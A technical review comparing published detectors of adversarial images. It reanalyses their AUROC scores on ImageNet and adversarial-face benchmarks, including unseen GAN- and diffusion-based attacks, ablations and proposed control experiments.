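Wang and colleagues report that Perturbation Forgery takes 0.0485 seconds per image and EPS-AD takes almost four seconds, which is 82 times as long. At those speeds, the same equipment could check about 1.8 million images a day with Perturbation Forgery and about 22,000 with EPS-AD. Zhang and colleagues report a faster time for EPS-AD, which would reduce the ratio to about 49.

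The smaller differences in the table are less reliable, because the times depend on how a program loads and groups the images. Using an older graphics card, Deng and colleagues ran LiBRe on a batch of 32 images in less than 0.07 seconds, or about 0.2 seconds per 100 images. LiBRe also classifies the image in the same pass, whereas SPAD and Perturbation Forgery run in addition to the target model.

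EPS-AD can run faster with fewer noise levels or smaller images. Zhang and colleagues tested both options on the ℓ2 version of FGSM. With 20 levels instead of 50, the time per ImageNet image fell from 2.37 seconds to 0.99, and AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.992. With 50 levels and images shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, EPS-AD took 0.78 seconds per image and had an AUROC of 0.999. That is still about 16 times as long as Perturbation Forgery takes. EPS-AD took only 0.043 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, so its slowness is mainly a problem for larger images.

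## How well do detectors find unseen attacks on ImageNet?

On ImageNet100, the best detectors separate gradient-based attacks from clean images almost perfectly but do worse on attacks that use generator networks or diffusion models. In Wang and colleagues' tests, EPS-AD was the strongest detector of gradient-based attacks, yet it scored below 0.5 on both diffusion-based attacks. Perturbation Forgery scored at least 0.92 on all 13 attacks, but its scores on the diffusion-based ones are hard to interpret because a diffusion model may leave traces in an image even without an attack. Reported scores for newer detectors are in the same range, but their tests differ too much to rank them.

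### Gradient-based attacks

The table shows the AUROC of five detectors on eight attacks. BPDA+EOT works around defences that block or randomise gradients. Minimum-Margin pushes the classifier's confidence in the correct label as far as it can below its confidence in some other label. The last row averages the others.

| Attack | LID | LiBRe | SPAD | EPS-AD | Perturbation Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
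| BIM | 0.9782 | 0.9259 | 0.9846 | 0.9998 | 0.9911 |
| PGD | 0.9750 | 0.9548 | 0.9851 | 0.9989 | 0.9912 |
| DIM | 0.8942 | 0.9243 | 0.9815 | 0.9923 | 0.9863 |
| MIM | 0.9146 | 0.8725 | 0.9820 | 0.9918 | 0.9931 |
| NIM | 0.8977 | 0.9013 | 0.9823 | 0.9972 | 0.9934 |
| AutoAttack | 0.9124 | 0.8653 | 0.9890 | 0.9998 | 0.9941 |
| BPDA+EOT | 0.9202 | 0.8714 | 0.9885 | 0.9985 | 0.9927 |
| Minimum-Margin | 0.9227 | 0.8573 | 0.9811 | 0.9923 | 0.9944 |
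| Average | 0.9269 | 0.8966 | 0.9843 | 0.9963 | 0.9920 |

EPS-AD scores highest on six of the eight attacks, and Perturbation Forgery scores highest on the other two, Minimum-Margin and MIM. Wang and colleagues' summary table includes only MIM, which makes Perturbation Forgery look more accurate than EPS-AD. On average, however, Perturbation Forgery ranks 0.8% of pairs wrongly, about twice as many as EPS-AD.

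Sampling error could easily explain both of Perturbation Forgery's leads, but not EPS-AD's leads on BIM, PGD, AutoAttack and BPDA+EOT. EPS-AD's leads are small, though, and operators of a busy service might accept an AUROC of 0.992 instead of 0.996 because Perturbation Forgery runs about 80 times as fast.

SPAD trains without any attack noise, yet its average AUROC is only 0.008 below Perturbation Forgery's. Perturbation Forgery's sample of FGSM noise, and the random variations built on it, therefore seem to add little against gradient-based attacks beyond what SPAD's simpler noise achieves.

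LID and LiBRe, which depend on the target model, score lower on average and vary more across attacks than the other three detectors, which use only the image. LID's AUROC drops from 0.978 on BIM to 0.894 on DIM, while the AUROC of each image-only detector varies by less than 0.01 across all eight attacks. For these three detectors, the eight attacks are almost equivalent to a single test, so eight high scores are weaker evidence of generality than they appear to be.

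### GAN-based and diffusion-based attacks

For the generative attacks, Wang and colleagues replaced LID and LiBRe with four detectors designed to recognise AI-generated images:

- CNN-Detection is an image classifier trained on pictures from a GAN.
- LGrad converts each picture into a map of another network's gradients and looks for generator artefacts there.
- Universal-Detector uses the image features of CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text.
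- DIRE reconstructs the picture with a diffusion model and examines the errors.

| Attack | CNN-Detection | LGrad | Universal-Detector | DIRE | SPAD | EPS-AD | Perturbation Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 0.7051 | 0.6144 | 0.7945 | 0.8976 | 0.9385 | 0.9674 | 0.9878 |
| TTP | 0.6743 | 0.6077 | 0.8170 | 0.9097 | 0.9064 | 0.6997 | 0.9678 |
| M3D | 0.6917 | 0.6068 | 0.8312 | 0.9129 | 0.8984 | 0.7265 | 0.9364 |
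| Diff-Attack | 0.3963 | 0.5586 | 0.9202 | 0.9097 | 0.8862 | 0.4700 | 0.9223 |
| Diff-PGD | 0.5260 | 0.5835 | 0.5531 | 0.9143 | 0.8879 | 0.1507 | 0.9223 |

The detectors rank very differently here. Perturbation Forgery has the highest score in every row. EPS-AD is still second on CDA, but its AUROC drops to about 0.7 on TTP and M3D, to roughly chance on Diff-Attack and to far below chance on Diff-PGD.

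Wang and colleagues write that their method, Perturbation Forgery, "significantly outperforms" the others. That fairly describes the result on TTP, where it leads by 0.058. It leads by much less on the diffusion-based attacks, by 0.0021 over Universal-Detector on Diff-Attack and by 0.0080 over DIRE on Diff-PGD. Even with 1,000 images of each kind, the standard error of such a difference would be about 0.009 for independent samples. So on each diffusion-based attack, an existing detector of AI-generated images did about as well as Perturbation Forgery, and DIRE came within 0.013 of it on both.

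Perturbation Forgery also does much worse here than on gradient-based attacks. An AUROC of 0.9223 means it ranks 7.8% of pairs wrongly, about ten times its average in the first table. Its two diffusion scores match to four decimal places, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. But variants of the detector also scored similarly on the two attacks, so the true values are probably close.

### Why does EPS-AD rank Diff-PGD images backwards?

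Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the uneven noise that generative attacks produce, which is difficult for detectors designed for gradient-based attacks. This could account for EPS-AD's AUROC of 0.47 on Diff-Attack, which is close to chance, but not for its 0.15 on Diff-PGD, which means that it scored the attacked image as more natural than the untouched photograph in about 85% of pairs.

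A likely reason is that images made with a diffusion model score as natural under a diffusion model, though neither paper tests this inference. EPS-AD relies on the density gradient, which points from an image towards more typical ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that a small gradient indicates an image in a region where natural images are common. Diff-PGD repeatedly runs its image through a diffusion model, which tends to remove features that are unlikely under that model. Real photographs contain grain and compression marks that such a model might remove, so the attacked image could end up looking more typical than the original.

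The theory behind EPS-AD shows how this could reverse the ranking. In Zhang and colleagues' simplified case, the averaged gradient S(x) of a natural image follows a normal distribution around zero, with variance σ_S² in each of d directions. The average squared distance between two natural images x and x′ is then:

E‖S(x) − S(x′)‖² = 2dσ_S²

Now suppose that an attacked image y is so typical that S(y) = 0. Its average squared distance from a natural image is only half as large:

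E‖S(x) − S(y)‖² = dσ_S²

EPS-AD rates an image as less suspicious the closer it is to the detector's reference set of natural images, so it would rate y as more natural than most natural images. The real detector uses a trained measure of similarity, so the calculation only illustrates the mechanism. The argument applies most clearly to the cleaned version of Diff-PGD's images, and Wang and colleagues may have used the other version.

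Diff-Attack may have avoided this reversal because its diffusion model is of a different kind from EPS-AD's. Diff-Attack uses Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed representation of the image, while the models in EPS-AD and Diff-PGD work directly on pixels. An image that is typical under one kind of model may not be typical under the other.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* provides some indirect support, reporting that EPS-AD had an AUROC of 0.96 on ImageNet images from another attack, AdvAD. AdvAD uses the mathematics of diffusion to calculate its changes to an image, but it does not use a trained diffusion model to keep the image realistic. EPS-AD therefore does not have trouble with every attack described as using diffusion.

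Even so, diffusion models cannot be the whole explanation, because EPS-AD also does poorly on TTP and M3D, which do not use them.

### What does the edge filter contribute?

Perturbation Forgery uses a mask to confine its training noise to edges within important areas of the picture. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the mask one at a time to see which ones matter.

| Version | CDA | TTP | M3D | Diff-Attack | Diff-PGD |
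|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mask | 0.9878 | 0.9678 | 0.9364 | 0.9223 | 0.9223 |
| Without the map of prominent objects | 0.9755 | 0.9585 | 0.9320 | 0.9197 | 0.9135 |
| Without the map of areas important to the classifier | 0.9864 | 0.9510 | 0.9262 | 0.9031 | 0.9062 |
| Without the edge filter | 0.9868 | 0.7235 | 0.6984 | 0.5231 | 0.5547 |

Removing either map lowers AUROC by at most 0.02, probably because the two maps mark many of the same areas. Removing the edge filter lowers it by about 0.24 on TTP and M3D and by 0.37 to 0.40 on the diffusion-based attacks. AUROC barely changes on CDA, which spreads its noise over the whole image. Wang and colleagues argue that a network trained on dense noise does not learn to detect small disturbances.

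This explanation is plausible, but the edge filter both reduces the number of noisy pixels and moves the remaining ones to edges. Another test could place the same number of noisy pixels at random within the same areas. If the detector still worked, sparse noise would be enough, and its position would matter less.

SPAD's results suggest that some detectors may not need an edge filter. For ordinary photographs, SPAD was originally trained using only noise that covers the whole image. If Wang and colleagues trained it the same way, this dense noise was enough for scores of 0.886 and 0.888 on the diffusion-based attacks. Part of SPAD's noise gives neighbouring pixels the same change, which makes it smoother than FGSM noise and perhaps more like the noise from Diff-PGD. An edge filter may therefore be one way to compensate for starting with FGSM noise.

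The same data suggest that EPS-AD scores low on TTP and M3D because it trains its similarity measure on FGSM images. Perturbation Forgery without the edge filter trains on dense variations of FGSM noise. Although the two detectors work in entirely different ways, their scores on CDA, TTP, M3D and Diff-Attack differ by no more than 0.054. Both may have learned what FGSM noise looks like and missed noise that looks different. Their scores diverge only on Diff-PGD, where the unfiltered version scores 0.55 and EPS-AD scores 0.15, so only that result seems to need the explanation about diffusion models.

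### Is the detector finding the attack or the generator?

Universal-Detector is designed to recognise AI-generated pictures, not attempts to mislead a classifier. It still reaches an AUROC of 0.92 on Diff-Attack, the same as Perturbation Forgery to two decimal places, but only 0.55 on Diff-PGD. Diff-Attack rebuilds the entire picture with Stable Diffusion's decoder, which Diff-PGD never uses. Universal-Detector is probably detecting the decoder's output, and would do so with or without an attack.

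DIRE scores between 0.90 and 0.91 on every attack, including the three GAN-based ones, so its success on Diff-PGD does not show that it is detecting the use of a diffusion model.

The same doubt applies to Perturbation Forgery. It was not trained on any generator's output, so it cannot have memorised a particular generator's marks. But it learned to detect disturbed detail around edges, and compressing and rebuilding an image usually damages edges and fine texture most. Its AUROC of 0.92 on Diff-Attack could therefore come from the attack, the rebuilding or both.

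#### A control that would tell them apart

Researchers could find out by making two altered copies of each photograph. One copy goes through the attack, and the other goes through the same diffusion model with the same settings but without the attack. For Diff-Attack, this means only encoding and decoding the picture, and for Diff-PGD, it means adding and removing noise without taking gradient steps. Researchers should leave copies that the classifier gets wrong out of the harmless group, since the processing alone can sometimes cause mistakes.

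The detector would then score all three versions, which gives three AUROC values:

| Comparison | What a high AUROC would show |
|---|---|
| Attacked images against untouched photographs | The detector responds to the attack, the generator or both |
| Harmlessly processed images against untouched photographs | The detector responds to the generator |
| Attacked images against harmlessly processed images | The detector responds to the attack |

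Published scores belong to the first row. Suppose that Perturbation Forgery's scores for all three versions follow bell curves with the same spread. Its AUROC of 0.9223 on Diff-Attack would then mean that attacked images score, on average, about two standard deviations above untouched photographs. If the generator caused all of that gap, the second comparison would also give 0.92 and the third would give 0.5. If it caused half, both would give about 0.76.

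CDA, TTP and M3D need a different control because their generators are trained only to mislead classifiers and can't be run without the attack. The nearest equivalent might be a generator with the same architecture, trained to make changes of the same size that don't affect the classifier's prediction.

Wang and colleagues' main experiments do not include such a control. *Provable Adversarial Detection* describes a similar check that uses random noise in place of a generator. On CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, its detector had an AUROC of 0.99 and an accuracy of 96.4%. The paper presents these results as evidence that ordinary noise does not trigger the detector.

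The signal a detector uses matters even when it catches the attack. People also use diffusion models to retouch, enlarge and create harmless pictures, and a detector that responds to the generator would flag many of these. It might also miss an attacker who switched to a generator with fainter traces.

### Newer detectors on full ImageNet

The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* compares an image's neighbours in two spaces. The first consists of a classifier's internal features, where images of the same class form clusters. The second comes from a rounding step that destroys these clusters. It rounds every pixel value up or down to a neighbouring prime number, according to a secret bit. With two decimal places, for example, 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the program stores either 0.37 or 0.41.

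An attack pushes an image into the wrong cluster in the first space but usually changes its neighbours in the second space much less. The detector describes this mismatch with six numbers. Four compare the pattern of distances among the neighbours or among their labels, and two compare the mix of labels. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, then classifies the image as attacked or clean.

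The researchers tested the new detector on ImageNet with ResNet-18 as the target model. They used six attacks: PGD, AdvAD, a visible patch, two attacks designed to transfer between models (PGN and BSR), and Square, which searches at random instead of using gradients. The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 for EPS-AD. The two tied at 0.98 on PGD, and the new detector led by 0.03 or 0.04 on the other five attacks. The "provable" in the title refers to a mathematical result that depends on assumptions about how the classifier's features react to small changes, and that result does not guarantee these scores.

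An older detector based on Mahalanobis distance did very badly in the same test, with AUROC scores between 0.49 and 0.55. At its chosen threshold it flagged practically every image, natural or not. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, try to make this approach more reliable. Their detector takes an image's features z from a ResNet and measures the distance to the nearest class of natural images:

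d(z) = min_j (z − μ_j)ᵀ Σ_j⁻¹ (z − μ_j)

Here μ_j is the average of the features for class j, and Σ_j describes how they vary. Dividing by the variation gives the most weight to unusual values in features that normally vary little. If the features vary independently, a feature three units from its average adds 9 to the distance when its standard deviation is 1, but only 1 when its standard deviation is 3.

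A few odd images can distort μ_j and Σ_j, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues ignore either the most unusual images or the most unusual individual values when estimating these parameters. They need only natural images to compute the distance, but they use labelled natural and adversarial images to train the final step, which turns the distance into a decision.

They tested the detector on ImageNet images altered with Diff-PGD and other attacks and show the results as a heatmap, but their discussion gives no figure for Diff-PGD. They report that the detector matched or beat older ones in easier tests, such as FGSM and BIM on CIFAR-10, but did worse than the standard Mahalanobis detector in harder tests on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They suspect that the estimates become unstable when there are many features and classes. The full ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the problem could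 be worse there.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

*FeatureLens* shows how much a detector can do with very simple measurements. It reduces each image to 51 numbers:

- Nine describe how the image divides into coarse and fine detail.
- Thirty-nine describe the strength and direction of changes in brightness, measured with the same Sobel operator that Perturbation Forgery uses for its edge filter.
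- Two describe edges and texture.
- One measures the distance from a set of normal images.

A small classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters then labels the image as adversarial or clean. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, C&W (which looks for a very small change that still misleads the attacked model) and DAmageNet, a collection of adversarial images based on ImageNet. Accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.75% when the training and test attacks were the same, and between 86.17% and 99.6% when they differed.

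An accuracy of 86.17% converts roughly to an AUROC of 0.94, assuming equal numbers of natural and adversarial images, bell-shaped score distributions and the best possible threshold. The AUROC could be higher if the threshold suited the training attack but not the new one.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector that uses CLIP-style models to compare an image with general text prompts in seven categories. The detector summarises the pattern of matches in 43 numbers, including how much the matches change when it slightly shifts or blurs the image. A small neural network, trained on natural and PGD images, turns these numbers into a score.

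The detector's test used Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and fewer classes. The table shows AUROC on four attacks that the detector had not trained on, for three CLIP-style models with different image encoders. The Flow attack bends the picture slightly instead of adding noise. The "confidence" columns show a simple baseline that uses only the highest probability the model gives to any label.

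| Attack | ViT-B/16: detector | ViT-B/16: confidence | ViT-B/32: detector | ViT-B/32: confidence | ConvNeXt: detector | ConvNeXt: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.9871 | 0.9998 | 0.9150 | 0.9950 | 0.9770 | 0.9877 |
| MIM | 0.9950 | 0.9988 | 0.9280 | 0.9361 | 0.9900 | 0.9495 |
| Flow | 0.9656 | 0.9945 | 0.9130 | 0.9031 | 0.9013 | 0.6805 |
| AutoAttack | 0.9981 | 0.9996 | 0.9220 | 0.9699 | 0.9761 | 0.9527 |

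The simple baseline scores higher than the detector in eight of the twelve comparisons, which makes the detector's high scores on Tiny-ImageNet less impressive. But the detector is more consistent, with a lowest score of 0.90 compared with 0.68 for the baseline. On STL-10, another dataset of small images, the baseline scores only 0.63 on C&W with ViT-B/16, while the detector scores 0.93.

The detector generalizes best to attacks that resemble PGD. Training on PGD instead of the attack being tested lowered AUROC by less than 0.02 on MIM and by 0.03 to 0.09 on Flow. The AutoAttack result is a weaker test than standard AutoAttack would be, because on Tiny-ImageNet Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran a simplified 20-step version instead of the usual combination of attacks.

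*Provable Adversarial Detection* tested a detector trained on FGSM and PGD against four unseen attacks, apparently on CIFAR-10, and the detector caught between 98% and 100% of the images from those attacks. If the test used equal numbers of natural and adversarial images, the reported accuracies imply that it also flagged 5% to 11% of the natural ones. All the accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be in a test with only 200 images. The paper says that its method consistently beat the others, but Feature Squeezing was slightly more accurate on the Square attack (94.5% against 93.5%).

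### Why the scores cannot be ranked

Two of these ImageNet comparisons include EPS-AD. On PGD, Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.9989 for it, and *Provable Adversarial Detection* reports 0.98. EPS-AD therefore misranked pairs of clean and attacked images more than ten times as often in the second test. The tests used different target models and different selections of ImageNet pictures, and other settings may have differed too, so a detector that scores 0.98 in one paper could be better than one that scores 0.99 in the other.

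Comparing each detector with EPS-AD doesn't show whether the prime-number detector or Perturbation Forgery is better. The prime-number detector beat EPS-AD on five attacks and Perturbation Forgery lost to EPS-AD on six, but the two ImageNet comparisons share only one attack, PGD, on which the prime-number detector and EPS-AD tied.

The other tests differ even more. Vashagh and Razavi-Far allow changes of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 10/255, two and a half times Wang and colleagues' limit. Their attacks target CLIP-style models, not ordinary classifiers. *FeatureLens* reports accuracy at a fixed threshold. Some detectors trained on finished attack images, while Perturbation Forgery had only a sample of FGSM noise.

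A fair ranking would require testing every detector on the same images, but Perturbation Forgery is missing from the comparisons in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, in Vashagh and Razavi-Far, and in Zhang, Hu and colleagues. None of the four newer papers lists TTP, M3D or Diff-Attack among its attacks, and those are three of the four attacks on which EPS-AD and Perturbation Forgery differed most.

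## How well do detectors find adversarial faces?

A detector that has learned only from gradient-based attacks can miss adversarial make-up completely. SPAD mostly fixed this in 2023 by using artificial noise. Perturbation Forgery did better in 2025, with AUROCs from 0.92 on the make-up attack AMT-GAN to 0.9999 on stickers, glasses and masks. But a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 might have to wrongly flag about one in six genuine faces to catch five in six adversarial ones. No published study appears to report AUROC on adversarial faces made with diffusion models.

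### Why gradient-trained detectors missed make-up

In the preliminary experiment by Wang, Xian and colleagues, four detectors trained on gradient-based attacks caught none of the 1,000 Adv-Makeup images. Two of them also missed most images from TIM, which is also a gradient-based attack. The detector trained on PGD caught 6.8% of TIM images, and the one trained on DIM caught 2.2%.

An overly high threshold probably doesn't explain the 0% detection rate, although it can make a detector miss every attack even if it ranks the images well. When the researchers trained SPAD's network on FGSM images instead of artificial noise, its AUROC was 0.521 on Adv-Makeup and 0.508 on AMT-GAN. Its ranking was so close to chance that a different threshold would hardly have helped.

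With the artificial noise, SPAD scored 0.966 on Adv-Makeup and 0.897 on AMT-GAN. The next best detector on Adv-Makeup was ReAct, a general method for spotting unusual inputs, which scored 0.776. A deepfake detector that re-synthesises each picture and examines the differences came within 0.015 of SPAD on AMT-GAN. If the test used 1,000 images of each kind, sampling error could explain that gap.

Wang, Xian and colleagues conclude that deepfake detectors do not generalise to adversarial faces, but the AMT-GAN result is at least a partial exception. The re-synthesis detector had been trained on CelebA-HQ, the dataset used in the test, which may have helped it.

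### What each noise pattern contributed

The researchers also trained simple detectors, each on one of SPAD's three noise patterns. The table compares their AUROC scores on CelebA-HQ with those of the larger system.

| Training images | FGSM | TIM | TIP-IM | Adv-Makeup | AMT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM images, no artificial noise | 1.000 | 0.724 | 0.661 | 0.521 | 0.508 |
| Point-wise noise only | 0.996 | 0.645 | 0.686 | 0.508 | 0.501 |
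| Block-wise noise only | 0.814 | 0.989 | 0.817 | 0.765 | 0.623 |
| Colour patches only | 0.655 | 0.707 | 0.680 | 0.855 | 0.780 |
| All three, without the maximum over regions | 0.992 | 0.968 | 0.885 | 0.900 | 0.820 |
| All three, full SPAD | 0.997 | 0.962 | 0.917 | 0.966 | 0.897 |

Point-wise noise, which changes each pixel independently, gave almost the same results as real FGSM images. Both worked on FGSM but failed against make-up. Block-wise noise, which changes neighbouring pixels together, reached an AUROC of 0.765 on Adv-Makeup, although its designers meant it for gradient-based attacks. Smoother noise therefore seems more useful against make-up than noise that varies from pixel to pixel.

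The colour patches helped most against make-up, as intended, but adding the other two patterns raised AUROC by about 0.04 on both make-up attacks. Taking the maximum over regions, instead of using an ordinary classifier, added a further 0.066 on Adv-Makeup and 0.077 on AMT-GAN. SPAD's success against make-up therefore depends on its network design as well as its noise. The single-pattern detectors also lacked SPAD's extra training objective, so combining the patterns may account for slightly less than the full 0.04.

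Combining the patterns mattered most for detecting TIP-IM. No single pattern scored above 0.817 on this attack, and the full system scored 0.917, its lowest score on any gradient-based attack.

### What counts as a successful attack on a face?

A face recogniser accepts two photographs as the same person if their similarity passes a threshold. Operators usually choose the threshold by its false accept rate (FAR), the share of pairs of different people that the recogniser accepts. The appendix to the SPAD paper uses FARs of 1% and 0.1%, which correspond to similarity thresholds of 27.25% and 31.99%.

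Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, call avoiding recognition "obfuscation" and passing as someone else "impersonation". Raising the similarity threshold for a match makes obfuscation easier and impersonation harder.

Wang, Xian and colleagues do not say which aim they counted, but their results suggest it was obfuscation. With a budget of 5/255, DIM succeeded on 0.84% of faces at the lower threshold and 1.72% at the higher one. With a budget of 10/255, BIM's success rate rose from 29.5% to 38.1%. Only FGSM at 5/255 succeeded less often at the higher threshold, by one or two faces out of 7,484.

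The very low success rates at 5/255 may also understate what the attacks can do. Each step of the iterative attacks in these measurements was 5/255, the entire budget, so the attacks could not make fine adjustments. The attacks that produced the images for the detection test used steps of 1/255, but the paper does not report their success rates, so it is unclear how many of the faces that SPAD detected would have misled ArcFace.

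An attack's success also depends on how a system crops and aligns the face. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025), attacks almost always succeeded when the attacker and the recogniser used the same face-finding program, but differences in preprocessing reduced the success rate by up to 78%. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) reports an even sharper drop for MIM images on a ResNet-50 recogniser, from 31.1% to 0.6%, when the images went through the recogniser's own preprocessing. So a test limited to successful attacks could contain very different images depending on the preprocessing.

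### The 2025 results

Wang and colleagues tested Perturbation Forgery on all six face attacks in their suite. The table gives AUROC, with a dash where they report no score. "Re-synthesis" is the deepfake detector described above, "High-frequency" is a deepfake detector that uses fine detail, and ODIN is another general detector of unusual inputs.

| Detector | TIP-IM | Stickers | Glasses | Masks | Adv-Makeup | AMT-GAN |
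|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.6974 | 0.5103 | 0.6472 | 0.5319 | – | – |
| LiBRe | 0.5345 | 0.9739 | 0.8140 | 0.9993 | – | – |
| EPS-AD | 0.9647 | 0.9462 | 0.9260 | 0.9578 | – | – |
| Re-synthesis | – | – | – | – | 0.5252 | 0.8823 |
| High-frequency | – | – | – | – | 0.6178 | 0.6511 |
| ODIN | – | – | – | – | 0.6325 | 0.6970 |
| SPAD | 0.9256 | 0.9975 | 0.9244 | 0.9863 | 0.9657 | 0.8969 |
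| Perturbation Forgery | 0.9885 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9762 | 0.9216 |

Perturbation Forgery has the highest score in every column, but SPAD is the only other detector with scores in all six. EPS-AD is missing from the make-up columns, so the table doesn't show whether it detects GAN-based attacks as poorly on faces as on ImageNet. Those columns also leave out ReAct, which beat ODIN on both attacks in 2023. ReAct's scores of 0.776 and 0.829 were well below SPAD's, so including it would not have changed which detector scored highest.

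The lead over SPAD is 0.025 on AMT-GAN, or about two and a half standard errors if the test used 1,000 independent images of each kind. On Adv-Makeup it is 0.011. If that test used the 333 bare faces in the Makeup dataset, this is only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues name LFW as the dataset for their TIP-IM test and give SPAD a score of 0.9256, but the 2023 paper reports 1.00 for SPAD on the same attack and dataset. The later test by Wang and colleagues used a slightly smaller budget, 4/255 instead of 5/255, which could make detection harder. But LID's score barely changed, from 0.690 to 0.697. If SPAD's earlier score is the right comparison, Perturbation Forgery has no lead on TIP-IM.

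#### Why stickers, glasses and masks may be easier

The three physical attacks have no pixel budget, so they can replace a whole area of the face with a bold pattern. Inserting the object digitally can also leave a sharp outline or mismatched lighting. Perturbation Forgery trains on disturbances along edges, and the border of an inserted object is a very strong edge.

Some detectors do poorly on adversarial faces. LID scored close to chance on stickers and masks. LiBRe, which measures how much several versions of the recogniser disagree, scored 0.9993 on masks but only 0.5345 on the faint changes made by TIP-IM. A mask could make the versions disagree even without an adversarial pattern, because it hides much of the face.

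The published scores for Perturbation Forgery also do not show whether it detects the adversarial pattern or just an inserted object. A useful test would add plain masks, ordinary glasses and harmless stickers to the same faces with the same editing software. If the detector flagged these too, a border control system that used it might stop everyone wearing a surgical mask. The test would matter less for a system that already requires an uncovered face.

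### A detector based on CLIP

CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (Yinghe Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to detect adversarial faces. The method leaves CLIP unchanged and trains a text prompt and a small network that adjusts CLIP's image features. This requires training 0.59 million parameters, compared with 11.18 million for a ResNet-18 classifier.

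They used CelebA faces and eight gradient-based attacks with a budget of 5/255. To test generalisation, they trained on one attack at a time and tested on all eight. They report accuracy and macro-F1 instead of AUROC. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its images that the detector finds with the share of images assigned to the class that belong there. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for natural and adversarial images, so both classes count equally even if one is much larger.

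After training on FGSM, the detector had a macro-F1 of at least 98% on six of the eight attacks, 94.44% on TIM and 84.39% on TIP-IM. Its accuracy on TIP-IM was still 94.47%. The two TIP-IM figures are consistent if only about 7% of the test images were natural.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 705 natural and 9,295 TIP-IM. An accuracy of 94.47% means 553 errors. If all of them are missed attacks, the detector catches about 94% of the attacks. It labels 1,258 images natural, but only 705 of them are, so the F1 for natural images is 0.72. The F1 for adversarial images is 0.97, and the average of the two is 0.844, which matches the published figure.

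The assumption that nearly all the errors are missed attacks is reasonable because the same detector was 99.95% accurate on FGSM images. If both tests used the same natural images and threshold, it flagged at most about 0.7% of natural faces. Catching 94% of TIP-IM images at such a low false alarm rate is a good result. By the bell-curve estimate, Perturbation Forgery's AUROC of 0.9885 on TIP-IM corresponds to catching about 81% at a 1% false alarm rate. The datasets and budgets differ, so this comparison does not establish which detector is better, but the 84.39% figure is not evidence of a weaker result than an AUROC of 0.9885.

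TIP-IM is a digital attack that makes small changes across the face, so Yinghe Zhang and colleagues cannot be right to attribute the lower score on it to differences between physical and digital attacks. The detector trained on TIM did much better on TIP-IM, with a macro-F1 of 96.69%. In the SPAD experiments, block-wise noise was the most useful single pattern against both TIM and TIP-IM. The two attacks may therefore produce similarly smooth noise, which a detector does not learn to recognise from FGSM images.

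CLIP's earlier training seems to help. The FGSM-trained XceptionNet in the SPAD paper caught 49.2% of TIM images, while the FGSM-trained CLIP detector, judging by its accuracy, caught about 98%. Both tests used a budget of 5/255. But "universal" in the title goes beyond the evidence, because the test includes no make-up, physical or diffusion-based attacks.

### How biometric tests report errors

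Researchers who protect identity checks usually report error rates at a threshold alongside AUROC. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning*, use two such measures:

- The average classification error rate (ACER) is the average of the share of genuine faces rejected and the share of attacks accepted.
- The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where those two shares are equal.

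An operator can interpret an error rate more directly than a ranking score. But ACER averages the error rates for genuine faces and attacks, and a bank would need to know each one. An ACER of 14% could mean that the detector gets 14% of each group wrong, or that it rejects 1% of genuine faces and accepts 27% of attacks.

#### Attacks left out of training

Liu and colleagues' dataset, UniAttackData+, contains 697,347 videos of 2,875 people. It covers 54 kinds of attack, including printed photographs, masks, face swaps and 16 adversarial attacks. Every person appears in every kind of attack, so a detector cannot succeed by learning whose videos are usually fake.

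One test applies attack methods from the training data to new people. Another splits the methods, with 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. The hardest test holds out whole types of attack. Detectors train on edited faces, adversarial attacks and flat physical attacks such as printed photographs, and are then tested on three-dimensional masks and AI-generated portraits. The table shows four of the nine detectors, including HiPTune, which Liu and colleagues developed.

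| Detector | Known methods: ACER | AUROC | Held-out methods: ACER | AUROC | Held-out types: ACER | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiPTune | 7.3% | 0.979 | 14.3% | 0.925 | 25.7% | 0.776 |
| CDCN++ | 12.8% | 0.945 | 15.2% | 0.918 | 37.6% | 0.679 |
| FA³-CLIP | 8.3% | 0.940 | 35.8% | 0.639 | 44.4% | 0.483 |
| CoOp | 14.8% | 0.909 | 43.1% | 0.596 | 72.0% | 0.209 |

FA³-CLIP had the second-lowest ACER of the nine detectors on known attack methods but the second-highest on held-out ones. Testing only on known methods would have made it look like one of the safest choices. For most held-out types, CoOp tended to score genuine images as more suspicious than attacks, much as EPS-AD did with Diff-PGD on ImageNet.

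Adversarial attacks make up about 37% of the fake videos in the held-out-methods test. Liu and colleagues pool them with the other attacks when computing HiPTune's AUROC of 0.925, so its AUROC on adversarial faces alone could be much higher or lower.

One test on an older dataset, UniAttackData, leaves all six of the dataset's adversarial attacks out of training. HiPTune had an ACER of 1.26% and an AUROC of 0.9888, while an ordinary image classifier, ViT-B/16, had an ACER of 5.22% and an AUROC of 0.9936. ViT-B/16 had the higher AUROC even though its ACER, the average error rate at its threshold, was about four times HiPTune's. It may have ranked the images well but used a poor threshold.

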